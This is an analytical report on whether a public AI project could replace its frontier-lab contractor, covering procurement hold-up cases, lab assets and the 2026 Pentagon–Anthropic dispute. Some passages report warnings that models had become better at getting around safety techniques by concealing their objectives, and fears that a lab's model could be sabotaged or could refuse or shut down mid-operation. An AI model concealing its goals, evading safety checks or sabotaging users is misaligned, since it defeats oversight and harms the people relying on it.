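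TransDigm could charge this much because officials didn't know its costs and often couldn't wait. DoD OIG explained that the rules didn't require officials to analyse a sole supplier's costs on contracts below a value set by the Truthful Cost or Pricing Data Act. They could rely on market-based pricing instead, which is a poor guide when there is only one seller. Federal News Network reported that six of the eight purchasing officials in the 2019 audit asked TransDigm for cost data and that it refused every time, though it later gave the data to the auditors. At least five officials said they needed a part so urgently that they had to pay the asking price.

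*When Compliance Is Not Enough* (2019), a post on the law blog Inside Government Contracts, says the 2019 audit found that both TransDigm and the officials had fully complied with the pricing law. The government could therefore only ask for a refund. TransDigm paid back the $16.1 million after a congressional hearing in May 2019. At another hearing, in January 2022, the committee's chair said that the company "did not change its behavior", according to the transcript published by the U.S. House of Representatives. The 2021 audit is weak evidence for that, because nearly all the purchases it covered took place before the first hearing. It shows that the practice continued after January 2017, but not whether public embarrassment stopped it.

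TransDigm may also be worse than most suppliers in its position. The auditors chose it because members of Congress had asked about its prices. At the 2022 hearing, the chair described its business model as buying companies that held sole-source contracts and then raising their prices. DoD OIG (2019) told Congress that the problem wasn't limited to TransDigm, but audits of one company can't show how common it is.

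The Pentagon depends on the F-35 fighter's supplier for information as well as parts. Lockheed Martin and its subcontractors hold much of the technical data that military mechanics would need to repair the aircraft. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in September 2023 that only about 55% of the fleet had been fit for missions that March, far below the target. More than 10,000 components were waiting for repair. The office listed several causes, including missing technical data and delays in setting up the government's own repair depots. This is good evidence that the Pentagon depends on Lockheed Martin, but not that the company withheld data to get better terms. The government had failed to secure all the data it needed early in the programme, when it had more bargaining power.

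### Cable operators and their cities

Studies of larger groups of suppliers are more reassuring. The economist Robin Prager examined cable franchises in 92 Massachusetts communities between 1973 and 1981 to see whether the winning companies kept their promises. According to Crocker and Masten's summary, most franchises had attracted adequate competition, and construction times, service quality and price increases were generally reasonable. Prager called the experience "quite favorable".

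Prager then surveyed officials in 221 communities across the country about delays, quality, responsiveness and serious disputes. Most seemed pleased with their service, and Prager concluded that opportunism wasn't very severe. But over 20% reported major disputes, construction delays, fair to poor quality or other problems. Officials were more satisfied where the city had awarded the franchise without competition. That fits what happened in Oakland, where the lowest bidder had promised more than it could deliver, though other differences between the cities could also explain the gap in satisfaction.

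In *The Efficacy of Franchise Bidding Schemes in the Case of Cable Television*, Zupan (1989) studied 66 cable systems. Prices tended to be lower where more companies had competed for the franchise. They were higher where the city had demanded extras such as free connections for public buildings, so customers ended up paying for them. Operators seldom broke their promises, and when they asked to renegotiate, it was usually because circumstances had changed unexpectedly. This doesn't fully rule out exploitation, because on Klein's theory an unforeseen change is what gives a supplier the chance to demand more.

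Zupan credited this to the same four restraints as in the study of renewals:

- Reputation: an operator that mistreats one city may lose business in others. Prager's survey gives this some support, since officials were more satisfied with companies that ran more than twenty systems.
- Penalties: the contract can make delay or poor service expensive, provided the city collects the money. Oakland settled for a small fraction of what its contract allowed.
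- Bargaining power: a city controls other things that the operator wants.
- Public provision: a city that could run the network itself has an alternative even if no other company bids.

Crocker and Masten object that neither author had a proper comparison group. If one city in five has serious trouble with its franchise, franchising is a success if two in five similar cities would have trouble under ordinary regulation, but a failure if only one in twenty would. Prager's national survey did include some cities that regulated cable prices, and their officials were less satisfied on five of eight measures. But the cities hadn't chosen regulation at random. Those that expected a troublesome operator may have been more likely to regulate, in which case the trouble would have led to the regulation rather than resulted from it.

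The surveys also measure exploitation imperfectly. A delay can come from incompetence or bad luck, and the officials who answered may not have wanted to criticize a company their own city had chosen. Even so, the findings make it unlikely that most cable operators behaved as TransDigm did. Such averages would protect a project less, because it would depend on one lab and couldn't offset a bad contract with hundreds of good ones.

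### Does familiarity help the buyer?

Williamson thought that long acquaintance could make a supplier more trustworthy as well as harder to replace. Beuve and Saussier's work on French car parks, in which moderate renegotiation made renewal more likely, seemed to support the idea that suppliers become more trustworthy. Jardine's doctoral thesis, *Does identity matter?* (2025), tested this idea on contracts between French municipalities and the largest car-park operator by classifying who gained from renegotiations over time. The results suggest that repeated dealings strengthened the operator's bargaining position and let it obtain additional profit from renegotiations.

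Both findings could be right. A town may renew with a familiar operator because the operator adapts willingly to new requests, and still pay too much for each adaptation. A project that judged its lab only by how smoothly they worked together could miss that it was overpaying. Jardine's evidence on renegotiation comes from a single company, though, so other operators may have behaved differently.

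Another chapter of the thesis studies French municipal purchasing between 2015 and 2023. It compares towns after close elections, in which chance largely decides whether the mayor changes. It finds some evidence that a new mayor improves procurement results, likely because there is less favouritism toward familiar companies. A project could try to get a similar effect by regularly replacing the officials who deal with the lab, but the new officials would know less about the work.

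### When the buyer exploits the supplier

Governments can hold up suppliers too. A company that has built a water system is in the same position as the owner of the installed printing press. Spiller (2008), in *An Institutional Theory of Public Contracts*, uses the term "governmental opportunism" for a government's use of its powers to exploit a company in that position. The government can pass a new law, impose fines for alleged defects or refuse a price increase that the contract allows.

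Spiller's extreme example is a water concession that the Argentine province of Tucumán granted in 1995. The province wanted lower charges than the rules permitted and pressured the company through regulatory decisions, decrees, court rulings and press releases. The company tried to withdraw, and the province then terminated the concession two years after granting it. The company still ran the service for another year before a federal body took over, so the province could damage the company's business much faster than it could replace the company.

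Companies that expect such treatment either stay away or demand compensation in advance. Spiller warns that demanding compensation can increase the risk, presumably because high early charges give politicians a reason to intervene. Independent courts and divided political power offer better protection. A lab might therefore trust a joint project more than a single government if many states had to agree before the project could change its terms. The state where the lab was based could still use its own laws to put pressure on the lab.

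A long contract is another safeguard. Crocker and Masten cite research by George Priest showing that American cities in the 19th century typically gave gas, water and tramway companies franchises of 20 to 30 years, and sometimes 50. The companies wouldn't otherwise have made such large investments.

Paul Joskow tested the connection between specific assets and contract length on 277 contracts between coal mines and electric utilities that were in force in 1979. In the eastern United States, a power station could choose among many small mines with similar coal and several ways to transport it. In the West, mines were larger and farther apart, their coal varied more, and power stations were designed for coal from a particular mine. Some stations stood right beside the mine. Joskow estimated how much each feature lengthened the contract, with other things equal:

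| Feature of the contract | Average addition to its length |
|---|---|
| Western instead of eastern coal | 11 years |
| Power station beside the mine | 12 years |
| Each additional million tons of coal | 13 years |

A western power station beside its mine would thus have a contract about 23 years longer than an eastern station buying the same amount of coal from a distance. This is strong evidence that both sides take the risk of hold-up seriously when they sign. It is weaker evidence of how often hold-up happens, since the contracts exist to prevent it.

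Most of the coal contracts whose pricing Joskow could identify raised the price in line with the cost of labour and materials. When the market price of coal fell substantially in the early 1980s, these contract prices did not fall with it. Many utilities could have saved money by breaking their contracts, and some did renegotiate, but most of the agreements survived. The mines got the protection they wanted, and the utilities paid more than the market price for years. Joskow thought the threat of legal action might explain why the agreements lasted.

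Uncertainty makes buyers and sellers less willing to sign long contracts. Crocker and Masten found that the turmoil after the 1973 oil embargo shortened natural gas contracts by about three years. A frontier lab might need to build secure facilities that no other customer wanted, which would call for a long contract, but neither side could foresee what the technology would require even a few years later. The lab could accept a shorter contract if the states promised to compensate it for the facilities on termination. That promise would protect the lab from hold-up by the project, but would also make the lab more expensive to replace.

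## Which of an AI lab's assets could a successor take over?

A company that wins a French water contract can use the town's pipes, and a new operator of Lawrence Livermore gets its supercomputers. A lab that replaced the project's contractor might get much less. It would need researchers who can train frontier models, the weights of the current model, a lot of computing power, and the know-how to use them.

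Anthropic is the best-documented example, though other labs may differ. In October 2026 it published its S-1, the prospectus an American company must file before it first sells shares to the public.

### The researchers

A contract can require a lab to put named researchers on the project, but it can't make them stay at the lab or join its successor. Courts generally won't order people to keep working for an employer. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, refuses to enforce most agreements that stop staff from moving to a competitor. A successor would have to recruit the researchers individually or as a team.

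Whole teams sometimes threaten to move. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday in November 2023. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and brought Altman back, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The staff wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had a position for every OpenAI employee, as quoted in Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*. Altman returned as chief executive within days.

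The directors had the legal power to run OpenAI, but 97% of its staff had signed a letter threatening to leave. Signing didn't commit them to going, since they wrote only that they "may choose to resign", and nobody found out how many would have left. Microsoft's offer was also unusually attractive, because the company had money and computers, had room for everyone, and was going to have Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, run the new unit.

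A project couldn't count on staff moving to its chosen successor in the same way, because OpenAI's staff were following a leader they wanted to keep. If a project terminated a lab's contract, the lab would still have its leaders and the rest of its business, so most employees would have no reason to leave. Williamson expected workers to be loyal to managers they know, which would favor the incumbent.

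Money can overcome that loyalty. Since 2024, large technology companies have made several licence-and-hire deals, in which the buyer licenses a smaller company's technology and hires its founders and leading engineers without buying the company. Microsoft did this with the AI developer Inflection in March 2024, and Google with the chatbot company Character.AI that August. Nvidia hired Jonathan Ross, the founder of the chip company Groq, as part of a licensing deal with Groq. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, reported that officials were examining whether Nvidia had designed the deal to avoid antitrust review. In 2025 Meta recruited researchers directly from OpenAI and other labs, reportedly offering some of them more than $100 million.

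A rich buyer can evidently assemble a team quickly. A successor could use a licence-and-hire deal to obtain the incumbent's methods and people who understand them, but only if the incumbent agreed to the licence. The companies that agreed to such deals were much smaller than their buyers, and a leading lab that had just lost a public contract to a rival would have little reason to sell that rival its secrets. Competitors could also hire away the incumbent's best people during the contract, which would leave the project with a weaker lab and no successor.

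Buying the whole lab would bring the team along, at least at first, but the lab's controlling owners would have to agree. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that will give the company's seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. A separate trust will choose a majority of the board. A government therefore couldn't gain control by buying shares on the stock market.

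Researchers' skills quickly go out of date if the researchers stop working at the frontier, which gives them another reason to stay with a leading lab. Those skills are worth about as much to one frontier lab as to another. Only what they have learned about the project's rules, tests and security procedures would lose its value if they left the project.

### The weights

Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, and the lab keeps its own copy. A successor could have the weights within a day if the project had a usable copy and the right to hand it over. Under both MacAskill's plan and the forecasting workshop's private-contractor scenario, the public side would get the model. A project that only paid to use a model on the lab's servers would have no weights to pass on.

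Even if the project owned the weights, the lab might dispute a successor's right to use them. The lab would probably build the project's model with methods and data, and perhaps an earlier model, that it had developed for its own customers, and it could argue that a competitor had no right to benefit from those. MacAskill's proposal to encrypt the weights and divide them among the founding members protects against theft, but a state that opposed the change of contractor might be able to block it by withholding its share, depending on how many shares it takes to reassemble the weights.

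The weights also lose value quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the length of the tasks that models can reliably complete on their own has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, the best models after a year could handle tasks eight times as long, so weights that kept services running during a one-year handover would be well behind the frontier by the end.

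What a successor could do would depend on what it received with the weights:

- With the weights alone, it could run the model and adjust it through further training.
- With the training code and data, it could repeat the original training and correct something that had gone wrong.
- To train a better model, it would also need the computing power to run experiments and the judgment to choose which ones to run.

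A contract that gives the project ownership of "the model" might cover only the weights. The incumbent could then comply fully and still keep most of what is needed to build the next model.

Running a large model cheaply also takes special software. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for distributing its work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. The company told investors that building it took "years of significant investment". A successor without comparable software could still run the weights, but probably at a higher cost.

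The successor might also inherit models with hidden faults. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic warned investors that misaligned models used inside the company could introduce vulnerabilities into the training of later models. It also said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. A successor that received the weights without the training records would be less likely to find such faults.

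### Computing power

The contractor might not own the computers it uses. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and, by the end of June, had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Jhallard's comparison of frontier labs to heavy industry therefore fits labs that own their computers better than those that lease them.

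OpenAI also leases much of its capacity. ServerNews' *Anthropic и OpenAI переключились на аренду небольших ИИ ЦОД* (2026), a Russian summary of a CNBC report, says that Anthropic and OpenAI had signed deals over the previous year for data centres of hundreds of megawatts or more. Google and SpaceX own large amounts of computing power and rent some of it to others. SpaceX merged with the AI developer xAI in February 2026. Alderson's *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (2026) describes SpaceX's agreements to supply computing power to Anthropic and Google.

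| Lab | Where its computing power comes from |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX; has begun leasing chips and buildings more directly |
| OpenAI | Leases large sites from other companies |
| Google DeepMind | Google's own data centres and chips, plus capacity rented from SpaceX |
| xAI | Its parent company, SpaceX, owns data centres and Nvidia chips |

Estimates of AI labs' computing commitments are hard to compare. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put OpenAI's at $750 billion and Anthropic's at $517 billion in September. Forlini put Anthropic's between $542 billion and $567 billion in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimated roughly $800 billion for Anthropic. Global Data Center Hub explains that such totals measure different things because the categories in the filing overlap.

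If the project changed contractors, the lab would still be the tenant of these data centres and owe the rent, so a successor couldn't automatically take them over. Some of the lab's agreements require payment whether or not it uses the computing power, which would give it a strong reason to use the machines for its other customers. The project could transfer the clusters to a successor only if it owned them, was the tenant itself, or had a contractual right to take over the lease.

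Without such a right, the successor would have to use its own machines or find new ones. Anthropic procures computing power 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, so the one-year gap in the worked example looks realistic, or even short, for a successor with no spare capacity. Spare capacity is scarce. ServerNews reports that Anthropic and OpenAI used to look for huge sites but by September were also interested in deals of 20 to 30 megawatts.

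The parts of a cluster also age at different speeds. Anthropic's equipment leases from the chip company Broadcom run five years, but some of Anthropic's power and building agreements last twenty. Anthropic secures the building first and commits to the chips later. A successor might therefore value the site and its power supply more than the used chips, which it would soon want to replace.

If the lab gave up a site, the landlord might be glad to let it to the successor, especially if a group of governments guaranteed the rent. Other parties might also have to agree. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a company that bought Google chips and leases them to Anthropic. The leasing company has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion. Its lenders would presumably want to know who would pay before they accepted a different lessee.

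A landlord can also use its bargaining position against both the lab and the project. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month under an agreement that runs to May 2029, but either side can cancel on ninety days' notice. If SpaceX cancelled and Anthropic had to order replacement capacity then, Anthropic could be short of computing power for another nine to fifteen months. SpaceX could therefore ask for a higher price to continue. A project that reimbursed the lab's costs would pay that higher price, even though it had no contract with SpaceX.

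Anthropic's main cloud suppliers also compete with it. Forlini reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in Anthropic and buy its products, and that Anthropic warned investors that the three companies might put their own computing needs first. If the project replaced Anthropic with Google, Google might be able to take over some of the work quickly because it has both a frontier lab and the computing hardware. But the project would then depend on a contractor that owned far more of the assets it used than Anthropic did.

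Anthropic has been trying to depend less on these suppliers. Under a scheme called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips itself and places them in buildings that other companies run for it. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* reported that Anthropic was also discussing leasing up to a gigawatt of capacity from a developer that the investment firm Apollo controls. A lab with direct leases would be less exposed to its rivals and would have more control over whether a successor could use the site.

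### Know-how when AI writes the code

A lab's know-how includes which experiments failed, why the training software works as it does, and what to try when a run breaks down. Employees used to carry much of this in their heads, but they carry less of it now that AI systems do a large share of the work.

By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company added to its software, up from a few percent before February 2025. Campbell (2026) reported that September that, according to Anthropic, Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

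A rival's own AI systems could make a lab easier to replace, because they could study an unfamiliar body of code far faster than newly hired engineers. Anthropic regularly gives its models code that trains a small AI model and asks them to make it run faster. In April 2026, its Mythos Preview model achieved a speedup of about 52 times, whereas a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach four times.

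In another Anthropic experiment, Claude-powered agents studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They tried to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Still, a successor that received the incumbent's code and data could probably learn to use them much sooner than Williamson's theory, which emphasizes experienced workers, would suggest.

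But it would need that access first, and the incumbent would keep its internal models. These can be better than any model on the market, because a lab may use a model for some time before releasing it. If the incumbent's engineers rely on such a model to maintain the project's training software, they would lose their main tool by moving to a successor.

The engineers may also know less than they used to. Anthropic quotes one employee as saying, of days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Another hadn't written any code for about five months. These are only two anecdotes, and Anthropic also reports that many of its staff now consider Claude's code about as good as human-written code. But if nobody at the lab fully understands a system, a successor can't gain that understanding by hiring the lab's staff.

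Choosing what to work on remains mostly a human job. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Anthropic thinks its researchers have an advantage in choosing problems and recognizing dead ends. It tested this on 129 moments when a researcher had sent a session in an unhelpful direction, and a judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggested next step to the researcher's 64% of the time. Because the test covered only moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement, it doesn't show that the model has better judgment overall. But the best model the previous November scored 51%, which suggests that the human advantage is shrinking.

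AI is also weak at some technical work that a successor would need. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that OpenAI's agents could finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). A successor with only the weights would face this kind of work, so it would want experienced inference engineers.

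As AI takes over routine work, a lab may depend on fewer people. Some researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents, according to Udinmwen, so one person can direct work that once needed a team. A rival can hire ten such people more easily than a thousand engineers, and ten people can also agree more easily on a joint demand, as the six Fisher brothers did in 1934. The project would probably depend less on most of the lab's engineers, but more on its internal models and the few people who direct them.

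The balance could shift further if AI systems begin to build the next generation of AI. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to "close the loop" in this way and a claim that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. If one lab did this well before the others, its lead would grow while the project was still deciding whether to replace it. If several labs did it at about the same time, know-how would matter less, and the project's choice of successor would depend mainly on who had computing power available.

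### How good is the next-best lab?

The project wouldn't need the incumbent's assets if another lab could do the work with its own. The top labs are close in quality, and their order changes often. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, partly because users disliked several of its models. In November, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. For ordinary work, each company could probably replace the other with little loss. General rankings don't measure how well a lab would do on the project's safety tests or work under its security rules, so they probably understate the loss from switching.

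Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are another alternative. Several groups have measured how far they lag behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one capability index, and its *Open-weight models* collects results on particular skills. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported an estimate of this lag by the British government's AI safety institute. *How far behind are open models?* used about 110 results from 17 tests and separated tests with public questions from tests with private ones.

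| What the test measured | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Cyber skills | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber skills | 4–7 months | Semafor |
| Tests with public questions | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Tests with private questions | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

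The private tests are probably the better guide, since developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. All these estimates may be too low for a public project, because its contractor could be using unreleased models. A reasonable working assumption seems to be a lag of eight to ten months behind the best released models and somewhat more behind the best internal ones.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, found that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. Both come from Chinese developers, so some member governments might be reluctant to rely on them. But a project that had downloaded the weights and had its own computers could keep running the models without anyone's permission, and could therefore maintain many of its services during a dispute with its lab.

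An open-weight model couldn't do the main job of a frontier project, though, which is to develop the most capable AI in the world. The states that set up the project would have to accept a model that was most of a year old, and they would still need one of the few companies able to train the next one. A rival lab close to the incumbent in quality might have no machines to spare unless it took them from paying customers. Like the California road builders with full order books, it might decide not to bid.

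### What would the lab lose?

Most of a frontier lab's assets are specialised to AI but not to any one customer. Its researchers, models and chips would be worth much less outside AI, but after a termination the lab could use nearly all of them to serve other AI customers. In the terms of the printing-press example, the lab earns little or no quasi-rent from the project. The project, however, has no comparable alternative use for what it has built around the lab.

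Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on computing power to serve the project, and the project pays it $12 billion. If the contract ended, the lab would lose the $12 billion but could sell the use of the same machines to other customers. The table gives a rough estimate of what the lab could earn from those sales. It multiplies the $10 billion by Anthropic's average revenue per dollar of computing expense in three periods, using figures from Forlini and Global Data Center Hub.

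| Period | Revenue per dollar of computing | Revenue from $10 billion of computing |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.63 | $6.3 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $1.83 | $18.3 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $2.07 | $20.7 billion |

At the ratio for the second quarter of 2026, the lab would take in $8.7 billion a year more without the project. It would still gain as long as the machines brought in at least 58% of that quarter's average, not counting any extra cost of finding and serving customers.

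The calculation is crude. Anthropic uses some of its computing power for training, which brings in no immediate revenue, so the average may understate what a machine earns when it serves customers. But a lab that suddenly had much more capacity to sell might have to cut its prices. Anthropic told investors that demand had consistently exceeded its computing power, which makes a large price cut less likely. The Information's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* similarly concluded from an analysis of planned sites that each server Anthropic connected sooner could be extremely profitable.

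Losing the contract wouldn't threaten such a lab's survival either. PitchBook (2026), a financial research company, counted more than 1,000 Anthropic customers that each spent over $1 million a year. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's cash at $131 billion. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew from $4.7 billion to $16.8 billion between the first and third quarters of 2026, even though the president had told federal agencies in February to stop using its products.

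For a lab in Anthropic's position, the outside option could easily be worth more than the contract, in which case the threat to terminate would have no effect. The lab might have signed for other reasons, such as influence over policy, access to larger training runs or protection from regulation, and it would then fear losing those.

This could reverse quickly. In 2025, a lab that earned 63 cents for each dollar it spent on computing would have been much better off with the project's $12 billion. Anthropic has since committed to pay for computing power for up to twenty years, assuming that demand will keep growing. If demand fell, it would still owe the money, and a public customer with a steady budget would become very valuable to it. The lab's managers would know whether they were in a slump or a boom, and the project's threat would be more effective in a slump.

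Security requirements and an oversized cluster could still tie some of the lab's assets to the project, although the cluster is less of a concern while computing power is scarce. The more the lab had spent on security and the cluster without a promise of compensation, the more a termination would cost it.

The ban on unapproved training in MacAskill's draft treaty might have the largest effect. A dismissed lab could sell its existing models, but it couldn't train replacements without permission. Those sales would soon decline, because open-weight models are less than a year behind. If the lab's managers expected the project to refuse permission, even though the project might need the lab again, the lab would have much more to fear from termination than Anthropic's present accounts suggest.

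## What happened when buyers tried to drop a supplier they depended on?

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude and gave the Pentagon six months to remove it from systems that relied on it. This is the closest case to a government dismissing an AI lab. Three other cases help show which of its circumstances mattered: Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's contracts in 2025, Intelsat replaced the American company that managed its satellites in the 1970s, and Britain removed the consortium that ran its nuclear weapons laboratory in 2021. The buyers differed in how much of the equipment they owned and in whether anyone else could do the work.

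### The only model on the classified cloud

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, most of which both sides accept. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had access to Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other contractors' platforms. One of these contractors was Palantir, whose Maven system helps commanders analyse intelligence and plan operations. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

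By early 2026 Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified cloud. Anthropic's clearance for classified work had taken 18 months of vetting, so a rival without the right approvals couldn't have replaced Claude quickly.

This dependence began to worry officials after American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used its model. Anthropic later called the question routine, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, saw it as a possible threat to the military's access. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael said on a podcast that the Pentagon's leaders then realised how dependent they were on one provider "without another alternative". They feared that the software might refuse a task during the next operation.

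### What the two sides wanted

The talks had started the previous autumn, when the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for unclassified work. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction on military use and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two, the bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare.

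The Pentagon mainly argued that the law and elected leaders should decide how the armed forces use a tool, and that a supplier shouldn't have a veto. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the "any lawful use" clause compulsory in all the department's AI contracts, so the demand didn't single out Anthropic. The Pentagon also objected on practical grounds. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception, which would have given a private firm a say in the middle of an operation.

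Anthropic argued that its models weren't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. It also thought surveillance law hadn't anticipated what AI can do with data on Americans. The company said it had never objected to a particular military operation. Its restrictions were only written terms, since it couldn't see or block what the Pentagon typed into Claude. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the two sides couldn't agree.

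Here the lab wanted tighter limits on the technology than the buyer did. A public project might well want more caution than its lab, but the bargaining problem would be much the same.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that the Pentagon had many other vendors. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of sensitive military systems, and would stop other agencies and the Pentagon's partners from working with it. Hegseth also mentioned using the Defense Production Act instead to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

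Hegseth's threats to drop Anthropic and to compel it to keep working undermined each other. A buyer that could easily go elsewhere wouldn't need to compel its supplier, so the threat of compulsion gave Anthropic a reason to think the Pentagon would find Claude hard to replace.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, a little over an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that used it more heavily six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred any company doing business with the military from dealing commercially with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The formal designation followed on 3 March, and later that week the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

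### Why add a designation?

The government could have let the contract end and bought another model, which would hardly have hurt Anthropic. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million evenly over the two years, the agreement would have accounted for only about 0.5% of the company's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Sales through Palantir and other contractors would have added to that share.

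The designation and the orders around it put much more at risk. Anthropic told the court that together they could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. Before the deadline, Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* had pointed out that a designation could scare off private customers as well.

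Officials instead cited security. Ending only the Pentagon's own agreement would have left Claude in products that other companies sold to the military, while a designation also covers subcontractors. In a memorandum dated 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines. The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic could access a model already running on military systems, and argued instead that the company might hide something harmful in a future version.

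That concern could justify keeping Claude out of military systems, but not making a company that sold boots to the army stop using Claude in its accounts department, as Hegseth's order required on its face. The government retreated from this position too in court. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the government's lawyers said that contractors could go on using Claude for other customers. Under the designation, they could even use it as a general tool for writing software that would run on a national security system.

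Judge Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticizing them, and that the audience was presumably other AI companies and defence contractors. An email supports the view that fear of sabotage wasn't the main motive. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. It would be odd to write this to a suspected saboteur, but less odd if the designation was also meant to pressure a company the Pentagon still wanted as a supplier.

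If the government was trying to pressure Anthropic, it failed. Anthropic kept both restrictions even though the government carried out its threat and the possible loss ran to billions. One reason may be that the company cared about more than revenue. It said that giving up the restrictions would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created it. Another may be that it could go to court, since a company has less reason to give in if it expects a judge to lift most of the penalty within weeks. Anthropic sued on 9 March, and by 26 March Lin had suspended the orders.

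### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and challenges to them go to different courts. The courts reached opposite results.

| | Federal court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | 26 March: suspends the designation and both orders of 27 February | 8 April: refuses to suspend the designation |
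| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |

Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The statute applies to an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, and Lin thought Anthropic didn't fit that description. Officials also hadn't shown that they had considered milder measures, as the law requires. Lin also struck down the ban across all federal agencies and the order to defence contractors, but rejected one of Anthropic's arguments, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

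The D.C. Circuit viewed the same events very differently. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas traced the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal to relax its contract terms. The majority found "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The judges worried that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), and they rejected the claim of retaliation. Krumins (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, summarizes the opinion as leaving it to the defense secretary to balance the risks of a new technology. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

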